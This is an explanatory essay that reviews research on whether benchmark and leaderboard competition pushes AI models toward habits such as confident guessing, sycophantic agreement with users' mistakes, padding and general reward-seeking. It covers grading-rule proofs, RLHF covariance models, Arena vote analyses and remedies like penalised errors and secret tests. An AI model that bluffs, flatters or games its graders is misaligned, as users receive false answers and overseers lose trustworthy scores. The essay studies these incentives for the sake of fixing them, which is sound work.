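# Can benchmark competition select for undesirable dispositions in deployed AI models?

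## What the question asks and what would answer it

A benchmark is a fixed procedure that gives artificial intelligence (AI) models comparable scores, such as a set of exam questions with an answer key. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish their scores when they release a new model, and public leaderboards rank the models. Few people in the field dispute that developers can raise a score without making the model much better. It is less clear whether the same competition changes how models behave once people use them. A developer that trains hard for a benchmark might end up with a model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer, writes more than needed, flatters its user, or uses loopholes to pass tests. These would be changes in *disposition*, a stable tendency in how a model responds across many situations, as distinct from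 what it can do.

### Four kinds of benchmark

Many of the best-known benchmarks are sets of questions with an answer key. AIME 2025 takes its problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond consists of hard multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Most use binary grading, which gives credit for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can't lower a model's score. Coding benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench are similar, but they grade a model's program by running it against automatic tests.

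Open-ended requests have no answer key, so evaluators either use an automated judge, a second language model that grades answers or picks the better of two, or ask people. On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, a visitor types any request, reads answers from two models and votes for one before seeing the models' names. By January 2024 the site had gathered 243,329 conversations from about 90,000 users, according to the founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024).

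Benchmarks scored with an answer key or a test suite mostly check the final result. When scores come from votes or a judge's grades, they reflect an impression of the whole answer, so tone, length and apparent confidence can affect them directly.

### How votes become a ranking

Arena rates models with a method borrowed from chess, in which the gap between two ratings determines how often one model should beat the other. A model rated A should beat a model rated B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives ten wins for every loss. In a 2026 snapshot of Arena's text ranking, Claude Fable 5 stood at 1506, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1493 and a small open model, Qwen3-30B, at 1382. By the formula, Claude should win about 52% of its votes against Gemini and about 67% against Qwen. Small differences in votes can therefore change the order near the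 top. A habit of style that swayed two extra voters in a hundred would add about 14 points, slightly more than Claude's lead over Gemini.

The Elo system in chess adjusts ratings after every game, which suits players who improve or decline. Most models stay the same after release, so in December 2023 Arena moved to the closely related Bradley-Terry method. Bradley-Terry uses all the votes at once to find the ratings that make those votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss.

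Giving each model a single score is a strong simplification. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it understates the gap between closely related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller model in its family, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Developers look at these odds when they compare a new version of a model with the old one. But correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard. Uneven sampling may be a bigger problem. *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (Michigan Engineering, 2025) reports that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. Neither problem concerns whether voters prefer the right things.

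### Where scores can affect a model

Training is the most direct route. Developers first *pretrain* a language model to predict the next word across a large body of text, then train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics and code, an answer key or a set of tests can supply the rating. For open-ended requests, developers commonly use a reward model, a second model trained to predict people's choices between pairs of answers by giving each answer a score. Most reward models use the same Bradley-Terry formula as the Arena ranking, as Bakshi and colleagues point out, although a reward model rates a single answer to a given request and Arena rates a model across all requests.

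Reinforcement learning cannot distinguish behavior that earned a score from behavior that happened to accompany it. If confident answers tend to score better than hesitant ones, training will make the model more confident, whether or not its knowledge improves.

None of this requires cheating. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, distinguish training on the actual test items from benchmark-specific training, in which a developer prepares data in the benchmark's format or tunes the model with feedback that follows its scoring. Benchmark rules often do not forbid the latter, and outsiders find it hard to detect. It can also raise scores substantially. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, kept the amount of training fixed and raised the share of Arena data from 0 to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated-judge benchmark that closely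 tracks Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. (Many of these researchers work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena.) They did not measure honesty or flattery, so the experiment does not show what else changed in the model.

Developers also choose among finished models through variant selection, in which they score several versions of a model and release or report the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased Meta variants on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4 in 2025. To test how much this practice can raise a score, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, and two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Most of these scores have margins of error of roughly 20 points either way, so the ranges overlap within each pair, and two pairs are a small sample. Variant selection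 changes what users get only when the versions really differ, since picking the luckier of two identical copies just inflates a score. If the versions do differ and voters like flattery, the more flattering one has a better chance of release.

That last step assumes that people receive the same version that appears on the leaderboard, which was not true of Llama 4 Maverick. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allows every developer to test several unreleased variants and provides for sharing conversation data from those tests with them. A developer that wants a ranking before public release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the ranked one. Arena presents the influence on developers as a benefit, writing in its *FAQ* that visitors' votes can "directly influence which models move forward".

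Benchmark competition could also shape models more slowly, through research. When a training method raises scores, other researchers write about it and copy it, and any side effect it has could spread to developers who never aimed at that benchmark. Singh and colleagues argue that benchmarks influence research directions and funding, but they do not measure this influence.

The remaining way benchmark competition could select for dispositions is through buyers. Chen and colleagues assume in their mathematical model of leaderboards that a higher rank brings more users and visibility. This assumption is reasonable and fits how developers behave.

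### What developers advertise

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builners* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 prominent developers released in 2025. Of the 139 releases, 112 came with at least one benchmark result, and the announcements mentioned 231 different benchmarks in total. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. AIME 2025, the most frequent, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, the tenth most frequent in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

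Doubts about a benchmark's quality also did little to deter developers. In July 2025, reviewers reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions of that benchmark came after the review. Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are now as much marketing as science.

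These figures are mixed evidence on whether competition shapes dispositions. Developers care about scores, but a developer that can choose which benchmarks to report is under less pressure from any one of them. The pressure should be strongest from the few benchmarks that nearly every developer reports, and none of the fifteen most popular in the study relies on user votes. They have answer keys or some other check on correctness, and ten of them test mathematics at least in part. If competition on these benchmarks encourages a bad habit, it is more likely to be guessing than flattery. The study covers only announcements, though, and a developer may watch its Arena rank closely without putting it in a press release. The researchers themselves used Arena performance to help decide which developers were prominent enough to include.

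### Three things that can happen when a score rises

Suppose a model gains ten points on a benchmark. The gain may be only score inflation, meaning that the score rose more than the ability the test is meant to measure. Or the model may have narrowed, improving on the kinds of task that benchmarks cover while staying the same or getting worse at others. Or its disposition may have changed, so that it acts differently in conversations that look nothing like the benchmark. One training run could produce all three effects.

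A model that has learned always to pick an option in a multiple-choice test has learned exam technique, and its score is a little inflated. If it also invents a figure when someone asks about the dose of a drug it doesn't know, it has acquired a disposition to guess. The benchmark score is the same in either case, so only tests away from the benchmark can tell them apart. Calling a disposition *undesirable* also requires a standard other than the score, such as whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right. A tendency to give longer answers, for instance, isn't necessarily undesirable, because longer answers are sometimes better.

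Two old maxims about measurement apply to different parts of this question. The British economist Charles Goodhart coined his in 1975, after central banks began setting policy by the statistical link between the money supply and national income and saw it break down. In the wording that Goodhart (2006) repeats, an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by those who want to use it for control. Benchmark scores once tracked general ability, but they become a poorer guide to it as developers train for them. Goodhart's law is a claim about the measure, so on its own it predicts inflated scores but not that anything else gets worse.

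The American psychologist Donald Campbell went further in the 1970s. He held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Police could raise it by failing to record complaints, which made the statistic inaccurate. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he had not committed, which corrupted the justice process itself. Campbell saw the same two effects in school tests, and researchers have since studied inflated test scores. He described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, and his law concerns people and institutions, who can see what a number is used for and adjust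 their work to suit it. It would take separate evidence to show whether anything similar happens to a model under training.

### Four conditions for a "yes"

Benchmark competition selects for an undesirable disposition in deployed models only if four things hold together.

1. *The scoring rewards the trait.* Researchers can check this without training anything, by working out which behaviour earns the most points under given rules, or by examining which answers voters and automated judges prefer.
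2. *Optimising the score instils it.* A reward may be too weak to matter, or training may find some other way to the points. The best evidence comes from experiments that train copies of one model with different scoring and then compare their behaviour on unrelated tasks.
3. *It persists in the deployed model.* Users get a version that may have gone through further training, or that runs under standing instructions from the developer, and either could remove the trait. This calls for measurements on the released models themselves.
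4. *Benchmark competition is the cause.* Here one needs to know what the developer would have done without the benchmark. Documented cases can help where a developer has explained its decisions, and so can research on accountability testing in schools, where the stakes attached to a test have varied between places and over time.

Evidence for the earlier conditions is much easier to get than evidence for the fourth, since outsiders rarely learn why a developer trained a model as it did, but it can't substitute for evidence of the fourth. If a company ranks high on Arena and its model flatters users, that doesn't show that competition on Arena caused the flattery, because at least three other causes could have produced the same model.

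The closest rival explanation is user feedback inside products. Chat services let people rate answers, and the companies that run them can see which users come back. A developer that trained on these signals would reward much the same agreeable answers as Arena's voters do, even without a leaderboard. A second explanation is that companies choose the personality deliberately. A company may write training examples or standing instructions that make its assistant warm and talkative because it thinks customers want that. The third is pretraining. Human writing is full of confident error, flattery and padding, and a model that has learned to predict it may pick up those habits before anyone scores its answers.

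Some of these causes can be tested for. A habit from pretraining should already be visible in the model before its later training, and one that comes from standing instructions should fade when the developer removes them. One cause can also act through another. If a company chooses a chatty personality because its chatty variants did best on Arena, that personality is part of the benchmark's effect rather than a competing explanation. Product feedback is the hardest cause to rule out. Arena's voters and a chatbot's customers probably like many of the same things, so either source of feedback could produce a correlation between Arena rank and flattery. Telling them apart requires evidence on timing, the developer's own account, or a trait that only one group rewards.

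## Formal models of what scoring rules and rankings reward

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Simple arithmetic shows that binary grading rewards guessing. Binary grading gives 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the answer key. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood stated with confidence.

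A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A guess now earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That is above zero only if p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only when p is greater than

t = L / (1 + L).

An error penalty of L = 1 sets the confidence threshold t at 50%, L = 3 sets it at 75%, and L = 9 sets it at 90%. Exams for people have long used such penalties. Giving t points for an abstention and none for an error is an equivalent rule, because the two scales always rank test-takers in the same order.

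Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it always guesses, it gets about 8 of the 40 right and makes about 32 confident errors. Ordinary scoring doesn't penalize errors, so the guesser scores 68, eight points more than a model with the same knowledge that abstains when unsure. With a penalty of L = 1 per error, the guesser scores 60 + 8 − 32 = 36, while the abstainer still scores 60. They tie at L = 0.25, where a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of zero.

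This doesn't make guessing a general disposition, because a student who guesses in exams can tell an exam from a conversation. Kalai and colleagues think that language models usually can't, since neither benchmark questions nor ordinary requests state how errors are penalised, and they describe the models as always in exam mode. But a model that recognised test questions by their format could guess only on tests. The theorem is compatible with a model that guesses everywhere and with one that guesses only on tests.

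### How common the incentive is

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks to find out how common binary grading is. Eight came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two leaderboards that collect existing tests. The other two were SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam. Only one of the ten, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses automated judges to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions may still favour guessing, because a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

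Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The researchers don't accept this as a check on hallucination, because a model that got every question wrong but reported 0% confidence in each answer would have a perfect calibration score. Some tests reward abstention, such as the Bias Benchmark for QA, where "I don't know" is the correct answer to many questions. HELM puts that test on a separate safety leaderboard, which illustrates the researchers' complaint that special tests for honesty have little influence when the headline tests reward the opposite behavior.

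The survey is small and reflects leaderboards as of June 2025, but its main finding is hard to dispute. Google and OpenAI have both published results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, which all score an admission of ignorance as a failure.

### A fix that lowered accuracy

A developer that reduces guessing should therefore see its scores fall. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Developers often report plain accuracy on SimpleQA, although its creators did not intend that. In February 2026, the researchers applied a deliberately simple fix to four leading models, in which a model answered each question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. They scored the results with and without a penalty of 1 for errors, first without mentioning the scoring and then with the rule stated in the prompt, which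 they call an open rubric. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the fix and then with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty (ordinary accuracy) | Rule unstated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
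| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first two columns give the error rates, because the score with a penalty of 1 is accuracy minus errors. GPT-5 answered about 44% of the questions incorrectly without the fix and 14% with it, and Grok 4 answered 47% and 15% incorrectly. Most users would probably welcome that change, but ordinary accuracy fell for all four models.

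Once the prompt stated the rule, the fix raised every score. When the stated penalty was zero, abstaining made no sense, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead, and the gains of one or two points came from that second try. The columns with a penalty give clearer evidence for changing the scoring, because the original fix raised scores there whether or not the prompt stated the rule. Stating the rule also lets a model adjust without the fix. GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18 because the prompt included a one-point penalty for errors. None of the models adjusted enough, though. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the fix, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher.

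Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylised and warn against using it to compare the models, because they ran each at its default settings and did not equalise costs. They also concede that real users rarely state how sure an answer should be, so a test without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use. Their three categories (right, wrong, abstained) leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1847", which are often the most useful.

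One row also counts against a strong reading of the incentive. Claude Opus 4.5 gained nine points of accuracy when the prompt told it to guess, so its usual readiness to abstain lowered its score under the standard scoring, and Anthropic released it anyway. Kalai and colleagues write that developers optimise scores throughout development, in their choice of data, architecture and algorithms, but they don't document a case in which a developer dropped a more honest model because it scored lower. Developers can also penalise errors in their own reinforcement learning, even if public benchmarks don't.

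### Guessing that starts before any benchmark

The other half of the Kalai paper concerns pretraining, one of the rival explanations for undesirable behaviour in released models. Its central theorem uses a language model as a true-or-false classifier, which accepts any statement to which the model assigns a probability above a cutoff. The theorem shows that the model's rate of writing falsehoods is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an even mix of true statements and random errors, minus two corrections. The first correction is small when possible errors far outnumber possible truths, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong for every one that is right. The second is small when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, which pretraining is designed to achieve.

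Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by reading them. For these facts, the researchers show that the rate of falsehoods is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely invent a country's capital, because capitals appear many times.

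On this account, pretraining, not benchmarks, creates the habit of guessing. Later training could remove much of it, but binary grading gives developers a reason to leave some of it in place. This claim is weaker than the paper's title might suggest. The effect of benchmarks is also harder to observe if the claim is right, because nobody can measure the models that developers would have released under different scoring.

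### Traits that rise along with a score

Guessing earns points directly, but a trait that earns no points can also spread if it tends to occur in models that score well for other reasons.

A developer that releases the best-scoring of n versions of a model also selects for any trait correlated with the score. If the score and the trait follow a bell curve (strictly, a joint normal distribution) with correlation ρ, a version that scores z standard deviations above average will on average have ρz standard deviations more of the trait than the average version. The expected shift from picking the winner is therefore ρ times m(n), where m(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 27, the number of private variants in Meta's Llama 4 testing on Arena, m(n) is about 2.0, so a correlation of 0.3 would give the winner about 0.6 standard deviations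 more of the trait than the average version. The 0.3 is illustrative and wasn't measured on Meta's models.

With a shift of that size, the winner would have more of the trait than the average version about 73% of the time. Testing many more versions adds little, since m(n) rises only from 1.5 for ten versions to 2.5 for a hundred. If half the variation between versions' scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.3 shrinks to about 0.21, and the shift to about 0.4 standard deviations. If the versions hardly differ in how much they flatter, even a shift of 0.6 standard deviations may be too small for any user to notice. But a developer that starts its next round of versions from the last winner can repeat the shift.

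The same logic applies within training, where the candidates are individual answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work it out for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind that uses a reward model trained on people's choices. They assume the usual objective, which is to raise the reward without moving too far from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how hard the training pushes, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. It follows that the rate of any behaviour g changes by

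Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance across the original model's answers and Z is the positive rescaling constant. Sycophancy, here agreement with a user's false belief, increases if and only if this covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high rewards.

For light training, the formula simplifies to a change of roughly β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting), where p is how often the original model agrees with the false belief. For a given gap in reward, training changes the behaviour most when the original model agrees half the time, where p(1 − p) is 0.25. If the model agrees 2% of the time, p(1 − p) is about 0.02, and the same gap changes the behaviour about one-thirteenth as much.

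Shapira and colleagues also analyse drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. This shifts the behaviour by N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where g measures the behaviour and U is an answer's rank by reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The same algebra applies to choosing among N versions of a model. With N = 27, a candidate at the 99th percentile is about 21 times as likely to win as it would be in a random draw, and a middling one almost never wins. Because the winner almost always ranks near the top, the overall correlation between a trait and the score can be a poor guide to how selection changes the trait. A trait that is common among good versions but rare among the best ones could become less common under heavy selection.

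### Where a tilt towards agreement comes from

Selection and training amplify a bias in the score but don't create one. In RLHF the bias has to come from people's choices, and Shapira and colleagues identify when those choices favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They consider every pair of answers in which one agrees with the mistake and the other corrects it, and calculate the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that people prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's choices, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

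Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still earn less reward on average than correcting ones. Suppose that people prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs, and 1% of the time in a tenth, where the agreement is grotesque. Agreement wins 54% of the votes, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model would on average favour correction. A few blatant cases can thus protect against a mild general bias towards agreement, at least when training is light.

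The researchers then measured the tilt in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. For about 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Picking the best of N answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. This supports the mechanism but limits it, since corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts. A model was more sycophantic overall after full RLHF than before it. The proofs assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has.

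One untested conjecture in the paper is that people favour answers that agree with a mistaken belief because they hold that belief themselves. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as on Arena.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) extends the covariance idea to each training step. For any trait that can be read from the answer itself, an update changes the trait's average level by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each answer's probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average value changes from one generation to the next. In a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, reward depended only on answer quality. A second trait, which did not affect reward, increased when it correlated positively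 with quality and decreased when it correlated negatively. It could not spread where no answer showed it at the start.

They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user. They rewarded the model only for correct answers and varied how often the hint was right. The equation closely matched how much wrong hints came to sway the model, which is to be expected because the equation is an identity that holds for any update. Researchers can use it to account for a change in a trait, and possibly to catch one early, but not to predict which traits will correlate with reward.

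Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar aim. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups, and they want such measurements to replace the mostly qualitative arguments about why training changes a model's traits. Both frameworks apply to any training whose reward resembles a benchmark's scoring, though neither was built for leaderboards.

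*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, uses a toy model to hypothesize that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, meaning that a model reasons about what will earn reward instead of just doing the task. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every kind of test, whereas a trick suited to one kind helps only there. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. If real training behaves the same way, which has not been established, spreading competitive pressure over dozens of benchmarks would weaken habits specific to one test and strengthen a general habit of reward-seeking.

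### When only some of the work counts

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a related problem in how workers are paid. Their 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considers a worker with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, but who should also encourage curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests don't measure.

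The worker chooses how much effort to put into each of two tasks, t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). Even without a bonus, the worker does some of each task out of interest or pride, so in the model the first hours of work cost nothing or are even pleasant. If the employer pays a bonus for measured results on the first task, the worker works on that task until one more unit of effort costs as much as the bonus it brings. The worker works on the second task, which earns no bonus, until one more unit would be a burden. C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of effort on the first task raises the cost of a further unit on the second, and C₂₂ is how much an extra unit on the second task raises that same cost. Each extra unit of effort on the measured task then changes effort on the unmeasured one by −C₁₂/C₂₂.

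If the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the worker gives up half a unit of unmeasured work for every additional unit of measured work. The employer's best bonus is proportional to B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂, where B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. With a ratio of 0.5, the bonus should be zero if B₂ is twice B₁. Holmström and Milgrom thought this might explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even where an employer could measure part of the output.

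A developer can take the worker's place in this model, with benchmark accuracy as the measured task and admitting ignorance as the unmeasured one. The prediction then depends on the sign of C₁₂. Limits on staff time and computing power suggest that the two tasks compete. But some work serves both, since a model that knows more has less occasion to bluff. If C₁₂ is negative, pressure to do well on benchmarks improves honesty too. The SimpleQA experiment is a harsher case than the one the theory describes, because admitting ignorance directly lowered the measured score.

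Holmström and Milgrom's theory fits AI benchmarks imperfectly in another respect. Its worker neglects something valuable, which could explain why a developer never corrects a model's flattery, but not why a model would become more flattering. The theory's remedy is for the employer to reduce the bonus, but leaderboard organisers can't do the equivalent because they don't decide how much customers, investors and journalists care about the leaderboard.

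### A contest that never settles

In Chen and colleagues' model, a benchmark's designer can change how the test works but not the rewards for each rank, which are fixed. Each developer has a model of a given quality and can spend on benchmark-specific training to raise its score above what that quality alone would earn. The developers know the quality of one another's models, but the designer doesn't. Each developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus what it spends on this training.

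They prove that under current benchmarks this contest generally has no Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer would gain by changing its own choice alone. In an invented example, developer A's model merits 70 points and B's merits 68. First place is worth 10, last place is worth nothing, each extra point of score costs 1, and ties go to A. If neither spends anything, B can pay 3, reach 71 and take first place. A can win it back by paying 1, B can then pay one more, and so on until B would have to spend more than the prize is worth to retake the lead. B then does best to spend nothing, which lets A cut its own spending to zero, and the race starts again, so no combination of budgets is an equilibrium.

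The equilibrium analysis assumes that developers reset their budgets every round, which real developers don't do. It is meant as a baseline for judging whether the incentives could ever stabilize. The result makes it less plausible that developers will eventually all tune for the benchmark to the same degree and the pressure will disappear.

Their remedy is *tune-before-test*, which Zhang and Hardt had already helped to propose as a way to make rankings more consistent. The benchmark's organisers train every submitted model on the same small amount of benchmark-specific data before scoring it. Since the first stretch of such training brings the largest gains, a developer that has already done it privately has little advantage left, and further points are harder to gain. In the example above, suppose that the shared tuning raises the cost of each additional point from 1 to 4. B would have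 to spend 12 to win a prize worth 10, so B spends nothing, A has no need to spend anything, and the ranking reflects true quality. Chen and colleagues prove that, under what they call mild conditions, tune-before-test yields a single equilibrium of this kind. In a case study on one benchmark, after 3,000 steps of shared tuning, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 further steps, about 128 times as many, to change the ranking.

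In this formal model, a developer's spending affects its product only by raising the score. The analysis does not cover whether spending also makes the product blunter, wordier or more inclined to guess. Still, the remedy of tuning every model for the test could help with some dispositions. If a short course of tuning is enough to teach any model to answer every question on a test, a developer gains nothing by building in that habit beforehand and can release a model that abstains without losing its rank. The shared tuning affects only the copy under test, not the one users receive. However, the organisers must train each model themselves, which is difficult when a developer keeps its model's weights secret.

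### The case for secret tests

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, a gap that better preparation of the models can't close. A developer may know of others from its private tests and its view of how people use its products. But if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tests, the developer has no incentive to work on anything outside it. The paper proves that no fixed, published set can guarantee the best model for society if it omits a relevant task, however the evaluator turns results into rewards.

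The proposed solution is for the evaluator to reveal less. In the simplest version, the evaluator scores the model on one task drawn at random from a private list. The developer doesn't know what is on the list, so it prepares for every task it thinks might be there, giving more weight to the likelier ones. These may include tasks the evaluator has never heard of, if the developer overestimates how much the evaluator knows. The resulting model falls short of the best possible one by at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the tasks' real importance. B is the largest possible difference between any two models on any task, and the distance ranges from 0 when beliefs and importance match to 1 when they don't overlap at all.

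A score based on a single random task is very noisy. Using k tasks reduces the variance roughly in proportion to 1/k, but each round then shows developers more of what the evaluator cares about. If there are F tasks in all, Truong and colleagues bound the shortfall after t rounds by 4B × kt / (kt + F). No model can fall short by more than B, so if F is 1,000, the bound stops guaranteeing anything once developers have seen about 333 tasks. This takes 33 rounds with 10 tasks a round and seven rounds with 50. A leaderboard that updates weekly with 50 tasks would reach that point in under two months. To keep the incentives right, the evaluator has to keep discovering new kinds of task. Writing fresh questions of the same kind, as many regularly updated benchmarks do, keeps test items from leaking into training data but still lets developers learn what kinds of task the test contains.

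Of the models of competition here, this one can best account for disposition, since a "task" can be any measurement of an AI model, including a test of honesty or safety. A developer that suspects a hidden check for flattery has a reason to reduce flattery in general. But keeping the questions secret doesn't fix flawed marking. If every private question uses binary grading, guessing raises the expected score on all of them, and a developer that doesn't know which questions will come up has more reason to encourage a general habit of guessing than to prepare for particular topics. Random private tests should therefore discourage narrow preparation more than bad test-taking habits, unless some of the tests penalise those habits.

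### The missing quantity

In the models of competition, developers choose how much effort to spend and on which tasks, and the result is a level of quality or a set of abilities. A tendency to flatter or bluff enters only if someone adds it as a further task. The work on covariance models traits directly but takes the covariance as given. Shapira and colleagues' measurements show that its sign can change from one prompt to the next, so theory can't supply it for benchmarks in general. The proof about binary grading needs no such measurement, because the scoring rule determines which answers are rewarded. Voters and automated judges don't apply an explicit rule, so someone has to measure which answers they prefer. Even when the incentive is clear, a model may not follow it. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gave up nine points on SimpleQA by abstaining.

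## What voters and automated judges reward

Arena publishes samples of its conversations and votes, so researchers can work out which traits its voters tend to reward.

### Inferring preferences from votes

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of answers that people have already voted on. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair and picks the answer that shows more of a given trait, such as confidence, or reports no difference. The researchers then compare its picks with the votes.

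Their measure, *strength*, multiplies two numbers. Relevance is the share of pairs in which Gemini picks one answer over the other. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often Gemini's picks match the votes and p_e is how often they would match by luck. Because the order of the answers is random, p_e is 0.5 and κ is simply 2p_o − 1. Ties in the voting aside, strength is therefore the share of pairs in which the winning answer had more of the trait, minus the share in which the losing answer did. It runs from −1 to 1.

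The researchers applied it to 10,000 English conversations that Arena collected between June and August 2024. The table lists the traits that votes favoured and disfavoured most.

| Favoured | Strength | Disfavoured | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | More concise | −0.09 |
| More verbose | 0.16 | More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | Admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
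| More examples | 0.10 | Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 | Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

Most of these preferences look modest, but a small strength can reflect either a weak preference on a trait in which answers often differ or a strong preference on one in which they rarely do. If every pair differed in structure, a strength of 0.17 would mean that the better-structured answer won 58.5% of the time. If answers differed in admitting uncertainty in only one pair out of ten, a strength of −0.05 would mean that the more candid answer lost three-quarters of those pairs.

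Voters also seem to reward confidence about as much as correctness. However, an answer counted as "factually correct" if Gemini rated it more correct than the other, and Gemini, like a voter, could rate a fluent, confident error as correct.

Experts favor verbosity and structured formatting only slightly less than non-experts and AI judges do. In MultiPref, where experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged about 10,000 pairs, verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Structured formatting showed the same order, from 0.22 among experts to 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may follow simpler rules of thumb. Still, the widest gap between any two groups on any trait was 0.08, so replacing Arena's public voters with specialists would probably weaken the reward for length without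 removing it. In PRISM, a set of about 8,000 conversations focused on controversial topics, people had similar preferences for length, confidence and correctness but wanted more politeness and less casual language.

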